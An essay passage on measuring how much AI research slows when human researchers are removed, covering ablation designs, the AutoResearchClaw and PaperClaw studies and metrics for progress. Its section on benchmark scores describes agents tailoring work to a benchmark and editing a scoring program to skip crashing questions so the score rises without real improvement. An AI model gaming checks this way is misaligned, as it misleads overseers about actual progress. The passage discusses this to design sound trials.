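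These are equal only if the role contributes the same amount whether or not people fill the other roles. In three invented laboratories, people have just two roles, designing experiments and checking results. Each laboratory makes 100 units of progress with people in both roles and 40 with people in neither.

| How the roles relate | People only design | People only check | Loss from removing design | Gain from restoring design |
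|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each depends on the other | 40 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Independent | 70 | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| Each substitutes for the other | 100 | 100 | 0 | 60 |

Removing everyone costs all three laboratories 60 units, so a full ablation couldn't tell them apart.

When the roles depend on each other, a well-designed experiment adds nothing if nobody notices that the analysis is wrong, and careful checking adds nothing if the experiment could never have answered the question. An experimenter who restored the roles one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. When the roles substitute for each other, the person checking results catches every flaw that a better design would have avoided. An experimenter who removed the roles one at a time would conclude that the laboratory didn't need people, even though removing everyone would reduce its progress by 60%.

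Real roles will fall between these extremes, and one role may partly replace another while also depending on it. A researcher who interprets a strange result can trace it to a coding error that a reviewer missed, so interpretation partly replaces review. But interpretation also depends on review, because a coding error that crashes the experiment leaves her with no result to interpret.

### AutoResearchClaw

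The closest published experiment to this comparison is in *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). The system of the same name uses AI agents to take a research idea through 23 stages to a finished paper. The agents search the literature, debate hypotheses, write and repair code, run experiments, debate the results and write them up. To stop the system inventing results, a program checks the numbers in the draft against a list of values the experiments produced.

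Liu and colleagues ran the system on ten machine-learning topics in seven modes, which differ in the stages at which experts advise the agents. The experiments for each topic should take less than ten minutes on a single processor core. Papers received a score from 1 to 10, and a score of 5 or more counted as acceptance.

| Mode | Stages with expert advice | Valid papers | Mean quality of valid papers | Accepted, share of valid | Accepted, of 10 started |
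|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | None | 8 | 4.03 | 25.0% | 2 |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature screening, hypotheses, design | 8 | 4.28 | 37.5% | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | Analysis, drafting, final quality check | 6 | 5.08 | 50.0% | 3 |
| CoPilot | All six stages above | 8 | 7.27 | 87.5% | 7 |
| Gate-Only | Literature screening, design, final quality check | 10 | 5.03 | 50.0% | 5 |
| Thorough | Eight boundaries between phases | 7 | 4.86 | 42.9% | 3 |
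| Step-by-Step | All 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 50.0% | 5 |

Liu and colleagues report acceptance as a share of valid papers, which overstates the success of modes that fail on many topics. Post-Experiment and Step-by-Step both have a rate of 50%, but one had three papers accepted and the other had five. The last column therefore counts accepted papers out of all ten topics started. Thirteen of the 70 runs produced no valid paper. Eleven of those stopped at the drafting stage, where the system does not write a paper without usable measurements.

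Four of the modes cover every combination of early advice (before the experiment) and late advice (after it). The system produced two acceptable papers with neither, three with early advice only, three with late advice only and seven with both (the CoPilot mode). Adding either kind alone gained one paper, but adding both gained five. Removing either kind from CoPilot lost four papers, and removing both lost five. The two single losses add up to eight, which is more than the seven acceptable papers CoPilot produced.

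Removing either kind of advice cut the number of accepted papers by 57%, from seven to three, and removing both cut it by 71%, to two. The two kinds of advice helped more together than their separate effects would predict. Either kind alone multiplied the number of accepted papers by 1.5, so if the effects had simply multiplied, both together would have given 4.5 papers instead of seven.

Early and late advice corrected different problems. On one topic, early advice cut a design from 240 combinations of conditions to a feasible 60 and specified the right statistical tests. But a feasible experiment can still lead to a paper that claims too much, and early advice alone barely raised the average quality. Late advice made the claims match the measurements but couldn't supply missing measurements, and only six of the runs with late advice alone produced a valid paper. Gate-Only fits this explanation.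 It has advice at three stages, like Pre-Experiment and Post-Experiment, but spreads them across both halves of the project, and it produced five acceptable papers instead of three.

### Dividing the credit

A company might still want a single number for each group of roles. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, provides one by adding the roles in every possible order and averaging what each contributes when it arrives. With n roles, the share of role i is

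$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

With only two groups there are two orders. Early advice adds one paper if it comes first (from two to three) and four if it comes second (from three to seven), so

$$\phi_{\text{early}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(3-2)+(7-3)\big] = 2.5$$

Late advice has the same share, and together they account for all five extra papers.

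The Shapley value divides the credit consistently, but it doesn't predict the effect of any decision. A company that withdrew its early advisers would lose four papers if the late advisers stayed and one if they had already left. The early advisers' Shapley value is the average of the two, 2.5 papers. For a decision about whom to withdraw, it is better to report both losses than their average.

The split between early and late advice also depends on the outcome measure. Late advice contributes more to mean quality among valid papers, with a share of 2.0 points against 1.2 for early advice. If missing papers count as zero, early advice contributes more, with 1.5 points against 1.1, because late advice came with more failed runs.

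Liu and colleagues also removed components of the AI system itself, running each version three times per topic without expert advice and keeping the best result. The system completed papers on all ten topics without debates between agents, on six without automatic repair, and on four without either. Liu and colleagues describe the combined effect as more than the sum of its parts, but that depends on the outcome measure. It holds for completed papers, where removing both components lost six papers and the separate removals lost four in total. For quality, the separate drops of 1.37 and 0.79 points add up almost exactly to the joint drop of 2.15. For accepted papers, the joint loss is smaller than the sum, because each removal alone lost two and the full system had only three. Experimenters should therefore choose the outcome measure before they test whether roles depend on each other.

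### How far to trust the numbers

Liu and colleagues used what their appendix on the trial calls "scripted expert interventions" instead of live human participants. Every mode that covered a given stage received the same prepared input at that stage, so the trial measures the value of a particular set of instructions. A live researcher might do better by responding to what the agents had done, or worse if she were busy or missed the problem, so the 71% loss is not an estimate of what a research team would lose without its people.

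The comparison of early and late advice is also imperfect. CoPilot can pause when its confidence is low, so it may involve more than the six planned interventions. This might explain why Liu and colleagues report 19 interventions for CoPilot and 29 for Step-by-Step in the text, but 6 and 23 in their results table. They also describe Gate-Only as the only mode that produced ten valid papers, although Step-by-Step did too.

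Step-by-Step's result is the hardest to explain. The mode covers all six of CoPilot's stages and should have received the same advice there, yet it produced two fewer acceptable papers than CoPilot. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise from the extra interventions, most of which were simple approvals. If they are right, removing some human involvement would improve the research. But each mode had only ten topics, so chance is at least as good an explanation.

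Even the gap between seven papers and two might be luck. At best, CoPilot succeeded on five topics where Full-Auto failed and never did worse. If expert advice made no difference, a gap at least that lopsided would still occur about 6% of the time. The one-paper gain from either early or late advice alone is much weaker evidence. Running the unstaffed system three times on each topic and keeping the best result also gained one paper, at $3 to $15 a run. The ten topics therefore show how roles can depend on each other, but they are too few to measure how much.

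### A complete paper from meaningless results

One topic shows more clearly what the agents were missing. The topic was which kind of cross-validation to use when using a small dataset to choose a model. Cross-validation estimates how well a model will do on new data by repeatedly training it on part of the dataset and testing it on the rest. The methods differ in how they divide the dataset.

Without expert advice, AutoResearchClaw planned to compare eight methods. All eight had a measured bias and variance of exactly zero, so the experiment couldn't distinguish between them. An automatic check flagged the identical results, but the run continued and the system wrote a complete paper. The safeguard against invented numbers didn't help, because the zeros were real measurements. The paper scored 4.0.

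With CoPilot, the advice told the system to check that the methods gave different results, that the slowest one would fit into the time available, and that the paper claimed nothing beyond the logs. This time the system compared nine procedures, got different results and wrote a modest paper that stated its limitations. It scored 8.0. (Both scores come from the system's own final quality check, a stage where CoPilot also receives advice. Independent graders would be more convincing.)

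A simple program had already detected the fault, but nobody judged that the fault made the experiment worthless and decided to stop. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, draws the same distinction for statistics. Agents routinely calculate whether a result is significant, but they have no comparable method for deciding whether the test was appropriate or had enough data.

A person designing the experiment or a person interpreting its results could have prevented this paper. The designer might have asked for a small pilot run, and the interpreter would have seen eight rows of zeros. So these roles can substitute for each other, but only if the interpreter can order a new experiment. If she can only correct the draft, she can make the paper accurate but not useful. An experimenter who removes the design role therefore has to specify what the remaining people can send back to be redone.

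The advice also addressed the exact fault that ruined the unstaffed run. This shows that the right instruction helped a lot, but not how often a real researcher would think to give it.

Liu and colleagues also compared the two modes on 25 topics, including these ten, without requiring a finished paper. They scored the code, whether it ran, and the analysis of the results. CoPilot scored 0.648 overall and Full-Auto 0.596, a removal loss of only 8%. The loss was about 3% for writing and running code and about 15% for analysing results. These scores and the failed paper both suggest that the agents needed less help with coding than with judging what their results meant.

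### PaperClaw

*Harnessing Agents for Autonomous Research and Human-in-the-Loop Refinement* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system called PaperClaw. A person can comment on the work at any stage, and the system then repeats only the affected parts. The study compared a paper that PaperClaw completed alone with one that it improved using human feedback. An AI model scored both without being told which system had produced them.

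They report a tie, with both papers scoring 7.0 overall, although their table gives the unassisted paper 6.5. The two papers are on different topics, so a hard topic in one arm could have hidden a real difference or created a false one. The unassisted run in the comparison had also finished. Another stopped after checking whether its plan was feasible, and its draft, which had no measured results, scored 3.0. Including it lowers the unassisted average to 5.0 (or 4.75 with the table's figure) and raises the removal loss from 0–7% to around 30%. Three papers are too few to support an estimate, but the result depends heavily on whether stalled runs are counted.

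Ye and colleagues conclude that human feedback mainly rescues the weakest runs. AutoResearchClaw's results suggest that expert advice instead made the finished papers better. It didn't reduce the number of failures overall, since Full-Auto and CoPilot each produced eight valid papers. The systems, topics and forms of advice differ too much to say which pattern is more typical.

### Replacing people in a single role

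The best experiment on the role of proposing ideas is still an older one, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025). It randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each, with 19 of the ideas coming from human experts and 24 from an AI system. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out the ideas, and 58 reviewers judged the results without knowing where the ideas came from. The AI's ideas scored higher overall before the researchers tried them, 5.4 out of 10 against 4.6, but lower afterwards, 3.4 against 4.0. The final difference wasn't statistically significant when each idea counted once, but the AI's ideas lost significantly more of their original score.

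The AI system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the scores are out of date, but the experiment's design is still worth copying. It removed people from proposing ideas, kept them in every later role, and judged the ideas by the results of carrying them out. If reviewers had rated the proposals instead, removing people from proposing ideas would have appeared to improve the research.

The researchers could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. When one participant had to invent the method because an idea was too vague, Si, Hashimoto and Yang ended the project and excluded it. These rules stopped the researchers from repairing the AI's ideas, which was necessary to compare the ideas fairly. In a working laboratory, people would repair them, so the loss from removing human ideas would be smaller while those people stayed, and could be much larger once they left.

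Anthropic tested a smaller decision, the choice of what to do next in the middle of an investigation. It searched real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as repeated crashes in a training run. It picked 129 moments where the researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. Anthropic showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another Claude, with access to how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice.

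On the same set of decisions, the judge preferred the model's choice to the researcher's 51% of the time for Anthropic's best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for its best model of April 2026. The newer model did better, but this doesn't show that the models choose better than researchers, because Anthropic, as it acknowledges, deliberately picked moments where the researcher had gone wrong. In a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher's choice was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

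To combine the two results, we would need to know how often researchers go astray. If they did so at a share q of all decisions, and the remaining decisions resembled the strong ones, the judge would prefer the model at a rate of

$$0.64q + 0.20(1-q)$$

This reaches 50% only when q is about 0.68. If researchers went astray at one decision in ten, the judge would prefer the model about 24% of the time. The calculation is rough because many decisions are neither detours nor especially strong, and the 20% isn't for the April model alone. But it does show that 64% isn't a general success rate.

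The test also replaces the researcher for only one step. A person and Claude had produced everything before that step together, and nobody carried out the model's suggestion to see where it led. A model working alone would have to continue from its own earlier choices. Every session in the main set eventually got back on track, so these sessions don't show whether agents can recover after going off track on their own.

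Anthropic's evidence on code review has a similar selection problem. The company found that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website, all of which its engineers had missed. This shows that automated review is a useful addition to human review, but not how many bugs would get through if people stopped reviewing. Experimenters would also need a sample of the bugs that human reviewers caught to estimate that number.

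### Choosing roles for a first trial

Testing every combination of eight roles would take 256 arms. A smaller design would take 18: one with all eight roles staffed, one with none, eight that each remove a single role, and eight that each restore a single role. At the 122 projects per arm calculated earlier, the smaller design would still need 2,196 projects, which no company is likely to supply.

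A more realistic trial would combine the roles into two groups, as AutoResearchClaw did, but with live researchers. For each project, one coin toss would decide whether people propose ideas and design experiments, and another would decide whether they interpret results and review the work, giving four arms. With 244 projects in total, the trial could detect an average slowdown of 25% from removing either group, because every project contributes to both comparisons. It would need four times as many projects, or 976, to detect an interaction of the same size, where the effect of removing one group depends on whether people still fill the other. If the interaction were as large as the one in AutoResearchClaw's accepted papers, about 415 projects would be enough.

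The other four roles can stay the same in every arm. Agents already do most of the coding and can watch the runs. People outside the projects can continue to set goals and allocate compute, since a trial that assigns individual projects to arms can't remove them from those decisions, and the loss from poor goals might take months to appear. Every arm would also include the retained staff.

If the company has the resources, it might remove human review in a separate arm, because doing so could speed up the research. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck as agents produce more code. Without reviewers, the agents could merge changes immediately, and progress might speed up for a few weeks before undetected errors began to slow it down. An arm that removed both review and interpretation could show no change if the time saved on review offset the damage from misread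 results.

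## How to measure research progress in each arm

The removal loss depends heavily on how the experimenters measure progress. Suppose a company runs a six-month trial in which both arms start with the same method for training a model and try to reach a fixed test score with less computing power. By the end, the staffed baseline needs 50% less computing power and the unstaffed arm needs 30% less, but the unstaffed arm has run three times as many experiments. The table adds other invented results from the same trial.

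| Measure | Staffed baseline | Unstaffed arm | Removal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments run | 400 | 1,200 | −200% |
| Findings reported | 20 | 45 | −125% |
| Gain on a public benchmark | 10 points | 12 points | −20% |
| Findings that outsiders could replicate | 15 | 9 | 40% |
| Gain on a hidden test | 9 points | 5 points | 44% |
| Cut in compute for a fixed score | 50% | 30% | 49% |

All six rows could easily be true of the same trial. The company would conclude from the first three that its researchers were holding the agents back and that it had reached supremacy, but from the last three that it would lose almost half its progress without the researchers.

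### Compute for a fixed score

The last row gives a removal loss of 49% because it measures progress as the logarithm of the improvement in efficiency:

$$\text{removal loss} = 1 - \frac{\ln(1/0.7)}{\ln(1/0.5)} = 1 - \frac{0.357}{0.693} \approx 49\%$$

Dividing the 30% cut by the 50% cut would give a loss of 40% instead. Dividing the gains in output per unit of compute (43% in the unstaffed arm, 100% in the baseline) would give 57%. Logarithms are better because they give the same loss whatever the length of the trial, provided both arms improve at a steady pace. If each arm repeats its six months' improvement, the total cuts are 75% in the baseline and 51% in the unstaffed arm. Dividing the cuts then gives a loss of 32%, and dividing the gains gives 65%, but the logarithms still give 49%.

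The result also has a simple meaning in time. At a steady pace, the staffed baseline would have achieved a 30% cut in about 3.1 months, so the agents alone took six months to do about three months' work. This is close to what Cotra's definition asks for, since she defines full automation by the slowdown in technical progress. (The earlier calculation of how many projects a trial needs took the logarithm of progress itself, which is a separate step.)

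To measure the improvement, experimenters can train models of different sizes with each arm's final method, plot score against compute, and read off how much compute each method needs to reach the target. Chan and colleagues rate this measurement as moderately to highly feasible. The main expense is training models that the company will never use. This costs less if the improvements are to post-training, the stages that follow a model's initial training on a large body of data.

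Chan and colleagues warn that efficiency gains are hard to attribute to automation, because they may come from better algorithms, better data or larger training runs. A randomised trial largely avoids this problem, since both arms have the same compute. But measuring efficiency still ignores the best score a method can reach. If the target is 50%, an arm that reaches it with less compute but can never exceed 75% will beat an arm that needs more compute but could go on to reach 90%.

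Some improvements also matter more at larger scale. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison between the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. The logarithm of the efficiency gain was 77% larger at the larger scale. Agents that experiment only on small models could therefore miss the most valuable improvements, and a final measurement on small models would miss the difference too. Experimenters should fix the scale of the final measurement in advance and, if they can afford it, make it larger than anything either arm used in its own experiments.

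### Why volume misleads

Experiments, lines of code and reports are much easier to count, because a company's systems already log them. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity over quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people from its research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Anthropic's best model as they would without AI, and Anthropic suspects that even this is somewhat too high. The two figures would probably be even further apart on a common baseline, because the poll compares output with having no AI at all, while engineers in 2024 already had chatbots.

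The gap also appears outside Anthropic. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. If both figures applied to the same developers, each release would involve more than twice as much coding activity as before. Releases are closer to what users want than lines of code, but counting them treats a minor update and a major new product as equal.

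Converting an arm's output into the time humans would need to produce it can overstate the value of the work. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not otherwise have happened, so the company presumably didn't think it was worth four years of an engineer's time.

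Counts of output are biased towards the arm without human researchers, because nobody there has to read what the agents produce, so output can rise immediately whether or not it is any good. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that human attention has become the bottleneck for what agents produce. By August 2026, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees, and even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

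The number of experiments is still worth recording because it can help explain a result. In the invented trial, the unstaffed arm made about half as much progress with three times as many experiments, or about a sixth as much per experiment. That would be a reason to check how the agents chose their experiments before blaming their code or a lack of compute.

### How a score can rise without progress

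A benchmark score is a better measure than volume because it depends on what the new model can do, but it has a maximum. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that models now take only months to saturate tests that were supposed to remain difficult for years. Anthropic gives the example of CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research using the original code and data. Scores rose from about 20% to saturation in fifteen months.

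Experimenters should choose tests that are still far from saturated and record scores every month as well as at the end, because a ceiling on scores can hide a difference in speed. Suppose both arms of a trial start at 60% on a benchmark where errors in the questions cap scores at 95%. The staffed baseline reaches 95% in the third month and stays there, while the unstaffed arm reaches 93% in the sixth. The gains are 35 and 33 points, so the removal loss is only 6%, even though the agents took more than twice as long.

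Companies that run out of useful tests may have to use opinion instead. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. The model had saturated most of the autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

Luck can also raise a score. Suppose that random differences between training runs give scores a standard deviation of one point, and that none of the changes an arm tries helps. The best of 400 experiments would still look about 3.0 points better than the starting method, and the best of 1,200 about 3.3 points better. Luck therefore adds a similar amount to each arm's score, even if one arm runs three times as many experiments, and this makes the arms look more alike. Adding three points to true gains of 9 and 5 would reduce the measured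 removal loss from 44% to 33%.

Agents can also tailor their work to the benchmark. If they choose training data by its effect on a benchmark, they will tend to pick data that resemble its questions, and the model may improve on those questions but hardly at all on other tasks. Some of the questions may also end up in the training data, because many benchmarks come from public sources, as Chan and colleagues point out.

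Agents that can edit the scoring program may change the score directly, even if they aren't trying to cheat. Suppose a model scores 60%, and 5% of its answers are so badly formatted that they crash the scorer, which counts them as wrong. An agent that stops the crashes by skipping those questions raises the score to 63% without changing the model.

People do all of these things too, so they will also affect the staffed baseline. But a researcher who wants to use a result has reason to check whether it is real, and may notice that a score rose on the day someone changed the scorer. If people catch even some of these errors, the public score will understate the removal loss.

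If a removal ablation is meant to show how a company's production models would advance, it should measure improvement in those models, because a high score elsewhere may only partly carry over. For example, Anthropic gave AI agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor alone, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97%, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of compute, but their result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

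Measured progress also depends on the starting point. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns against reading this as a real-world training speed-up, because the size of the gain depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. Similarly, agents in a removal ablation could do very well on code that nobody had tried to improve, and much worse on code that experts had optimised for years.

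### Hidden tests and delayed replication

To limit these problems, an outside group can write a second test that neither arm sees. It should cover the same abilities as the public benchmark with new questions, and run on that group's computers with its own scoring program. Each arm submits only one final model, because an arm that could submit many models and see their scores could fit its work to the hidden test too.

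The final model also needs several fresh training runs with different random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices in a run). Averaging the results removes most of the luck that can make a single run look good. In the invented trial, the baseline's gain falls from 10 points on the public benchmark to 9 on the hidden test, while the unstaffed arm's falls from 12 to 5. Most of the agents' apparent gain was therefore specific to the public benchmark.

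A hidden test doesn't help if it has the same weakness as the public one. If both use short questions with a single correct answer, a method that raises scores only on such questions will do well on both. So the outsiders should include some tasks in a different format and keep them secret until the trial is over.

Much research produces a finding instead of a better model. For example, a project might show that a cheaper mix of training data works just as well. For these projects, the experimenters can ask an independent team to try to replicate a sample of findings from both arms some months after the trial. By then the company will probably have changed its models and code, so a finding that held only under the original conditions is unlikely to replicate. The delay also prevents agents from adjusting their claims in response to early replication results. The team should work from the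 written report, use new seeds and try at least one larger model.

In the table, outsiders could replicate 15 of the baseline's 20 findings but only 9 of the unstaffed arm's 45. If the team can't repeat all 65, it should choose its sample at random, because letting each arm choose would favor its safest results.

Even the number of replicated findings is an imperfect measure, because agents can split one result into five small ones, and trivial findings are often the easiest to replicate. Experts can partly correct for this by weighting each finding by importance before anyone knows whether it replicates. Correct but unimportant findings then count for little, as do findings that seemed important but failed to replicate.

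### Defects that appear later

Some work passes its tests but is later found to contain an error. Chan and colleagues propose that companies randomly sample code changes, data analyses and monitoring logs, and record each defect found, its severity and how long it took to discover. They add that the usual checks may catch human errors more reliably than AI errors.

After a removal ablation, the same auditors should spend the same number of hours looking for defects in random samples of code from each arm. Counting the defects that each arm reports would be unfair to the staffed baseline, because its researchers use the code every day and will keep finding bugs in it, while many bugs in the unstaffed arm will go unnoticed. The auditors should also compare work of the same age, since a bug from the fifth month has had less time to cause trouble than one from the first.

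The auditors may still be worse at finding bugs in code that agents wrote for other agents. To check, the experimenters can plant 50 known bugs in a copy of each arm's code. Suppose the auditors find 30 of the planted bugs in the staffed code and 20 in the unstaffed code, along with 30 genuine bugs in each. They caught 60% of the planted bugs in the staffed code and 40% in the unstaffed code, so the staffed code probably has about 50 genuine bugs and the unstaffed code about 75. This method works only if the planted bugs are about as hard to find as the genuine ones.

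The experimenters need to work out how much the bugs affected each arm's measured progress, because a count of bugs does not measure progress. The most direct way is to repair the serious bugs and measure progress again. A slow data loader might make little difference to the final result, while a bug that put test answers into the training data could explain an arm's entire gain.

### Expert graders and AI judges

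Experts can judge things that no automatic test covers, such as whether a finding matters, whether the experiment could have answered its question, and whether the conclusion goes too far. An expert would easily have rejected AutoResearchClaw's complete but meaningless paper on cross-validation. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* argues that people should more often grade AI on tasks from their real work, especially because benchmarks all seem to be running into the same limits.

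Expert graders are expensive and often disagree, and many will give a polished report more credit than it deserves. Their scores are also hard to turn into a removal loss. If unstaffed projects average 4 out of 10 and staffed ones 8, the agents haven't necessarily made half as much progress, because the step from 7 to 8 may be much harder than the step from 3 to 4. It would be better to ask each grader how many weeks the usual team would have needed to produce the result. If the answers average 12 weeks for the unstaffed projects and 20 for the staffed ones, the removal loss is 40%. These answers are guesses, but they estimate progress directly. Several people should grade each project, blind and independently.

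AI judges can grade thousands of outputs for the price of a few hours of an expert's time. Anthropic uses Claude to judge whether its coding agent succeeded in a session. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counts as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. Agents in an unstaffed arm would automatically meet the "without needing corrections" half of this standard because nobody is there to correct them, though the standard may be sensible in a staffed laboratory.

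A judge may also give higher marks to work that resembles its own. The judge in Anthropic's comparison of next steps didn't always favour the models, since it usually preferred the researcher's choice when that choice was strong, but it could still have had a smaller bias. If a judge overrates unstaffed work by just 10%, a true removal loss of 30% looks like 23%, and the laboratory passes Cotra's 25% test when it should fail. Adding more projects doesn't help, because the judge makes the same error on all of them. Experimenters should have people grade a random sample from each arm, measure how far the judge's marks differ from theirs in each arm, and correct the judge's marks accordingly.

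The experimenters should also choose the main measure before the trial. Otherwise, the company could pick whichever of six results it liked best. For projects meant to make training more efficient, the best measure seems to be the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a hidden test. For other projects, I would use the experts' estimates of progress in weeks, after removing findings that failed to replicate.

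### Epoch AI's scale and Anthropic's index

Companies are beginning to publish another kind of figure, the share of research that AI carries out. Epoch AI sorts its list of research tasks into six categories and then into narrower groups. Within the category for running experiments, for example, one group covers watching training runs and restoring them when something goes wrong. Its full scale from 0 to 5 is:

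| Level | Name | What AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | Helps occasionally with looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person does most of the driving |
| 3 | Collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction |
| 4 | Leads | Completes most of the task from a broad request, under supervision |
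| 5 | Autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and expects others to find better ways of making them.

The estimate that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August 2026 comes from the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which applies this scale to internal records. According to Mint, those records include Slack messages. Raj reports that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, so at least 64% was at level 3 itself. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. Mint explains that to reach level 5, an AI system would have to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without people.

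According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard method for this kind of measurement and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks. Toner and colleagues note that public evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on what companies volunteer, so outsiders have few ways to check figures like the 26%.

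### Why AI's share of the work is not the removal loss

The index's 26% figure does not mean that Anthropic could now do 26% of its research without people, or that it would lose the other 74% if they left. The index may well be, as Ghaffary describes it in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models.

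Suppose a project has twenty steps, all of which have to go right. Agents do nineteen of them and a person does one, such as deciding whether the result is real. If the person leaves, agents have to do that step too, and they get it right with probability p. Assuming the person always got it right, the removal loss is 1 − p. The company loses 5% of its successful projects if p is 0.95 and 90% if p is 0.1, even though the person did 5% of the steps in both cases.

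Removing the person may also save time. If agents working alone can finish r times as many projects in the same period, then

$$\text{removal loss} = 1 - rp$$

With r = 5 and p = 0.1, the company makes five times as many attempts without the person, each a tenth as likely to succeed, so it loses half its output. If r stays at 5 and p is above 0.2, it produces more without her than with her. This assumes that the company has enough compute for the extra attempts and can tell successful projects from failures. The second assumption is optimistic if she was the one who could tell them apart. The formula still doesn't include her share of the steps.

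Anthropic's research on the wider economy shows how much this kind of correction can matter. Anthropic weights the tasks in each occupation by how often Claude succeeds at them and how important they are to the job. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that Anthropic had estimated that widespread use of AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to US productivity growth. Allowing for failed tasks reduced this to between 1.0 and 1.2 points, and allowing for essential tasks that AI can't speed up reduced it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The data come from November 2025 and are weak evidence about a frontier laboratory today. Even the lowest forecast also assumes that people remain to do the essential tasks, whereas a removal ablation removes those people.

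A list of tasks can also leave out work that matters. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues that large research projects contain a lot of "dark matter" that doesn't fit into any category. If people do most of this unlisted work, the index will make a laboratory look less dependent on them than it is. The index can also make a laboratory look more dependent on people than it is, because they may be doing listed tasks that would be unnecessary once they left. For example, Epoch AI points out that AI systems might not need to write memos summarising their results if they have other ways to communicate with each other.

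A rating on the scale also depends on how much a company chooses to delegate, which may be more or less than it could delegate without loss. A removal ablation could test how closely the rating correlates with the removal loss. The experimenters would rate each project on Epoch AI's scale before assigning it to an arm. After the experiment, they would compare the removal loss for projects that AI mostly led with the loss for projects where it only collaborated. If the two losses were similar, a rising index would be poor evidence that the laboratory was coming to depend less on its researchers.

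## What short trials without humans have found

A search of news since October 2026 and preprints since August 2026 found no trial that removed human researchers from a working AI laboratory and compared its progress with a staffed baseline. A company may have run one without publishing it.

In the closest published trials, agents work alone for days or weeks on a research problem they were given or chose themselves. Most of these trials compare agents working alone with people working alone. That comparison can test for parity on the problem, but it can't measure the removal loss because no arm has people working with the same agents.

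### Two questions from unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Neither paper was public yet, so the agents couldn't have memorised the answers or looked them up. One of each paper's authors then reviewed the agents' version as if for the conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

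One question was about the personas that language models adopt, including how far people can control them. The other asked for a way to detect distribution shift in models that make predictions from tables. (Distribution shift means that the data a model meets no longer resemble the data it learned from.)

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, they had $3,000 to spend on the model, GPU credits, their own computer and full web access. People supplied the questions, the budgets, some general instructions and several AI reviewing tools. People also intervened three times during the runs, to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline from five days to six, and ask for a more readable rewrite.

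The agents had already submitted papers that their own AI reviewer rated "Weak Reject", along with a list of what they would do with more time. Someone then decided that the work was worth another day. In a removal ablation, that extension would count as a human decision about whether to continue a project.

The agents did all the engineering, including debugging rented processors, running hundreds of experiments and typesetting complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas, but rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

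### How the agents failed

In the distribution-shift project, the agent considered and dropped six approaches within fourteen hours, after small tests on data with artificial shifts. It had more than 100 hours left and spent most of them on a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could work, rather than trying a better test or a new approach. The reviewer called the argument a "proof by example" fallacy. In the personas project, the agent planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours, but stopped exploring after five hours because the first method had given some positive results.

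Kirgis and colleagues think the agents misjudged how much evidence a publishable paper needs and failed to start again when an approach didn't work. The agents constantly made small corrections, such as rerunning an experiment or adding a check, but never changed the overall plan.

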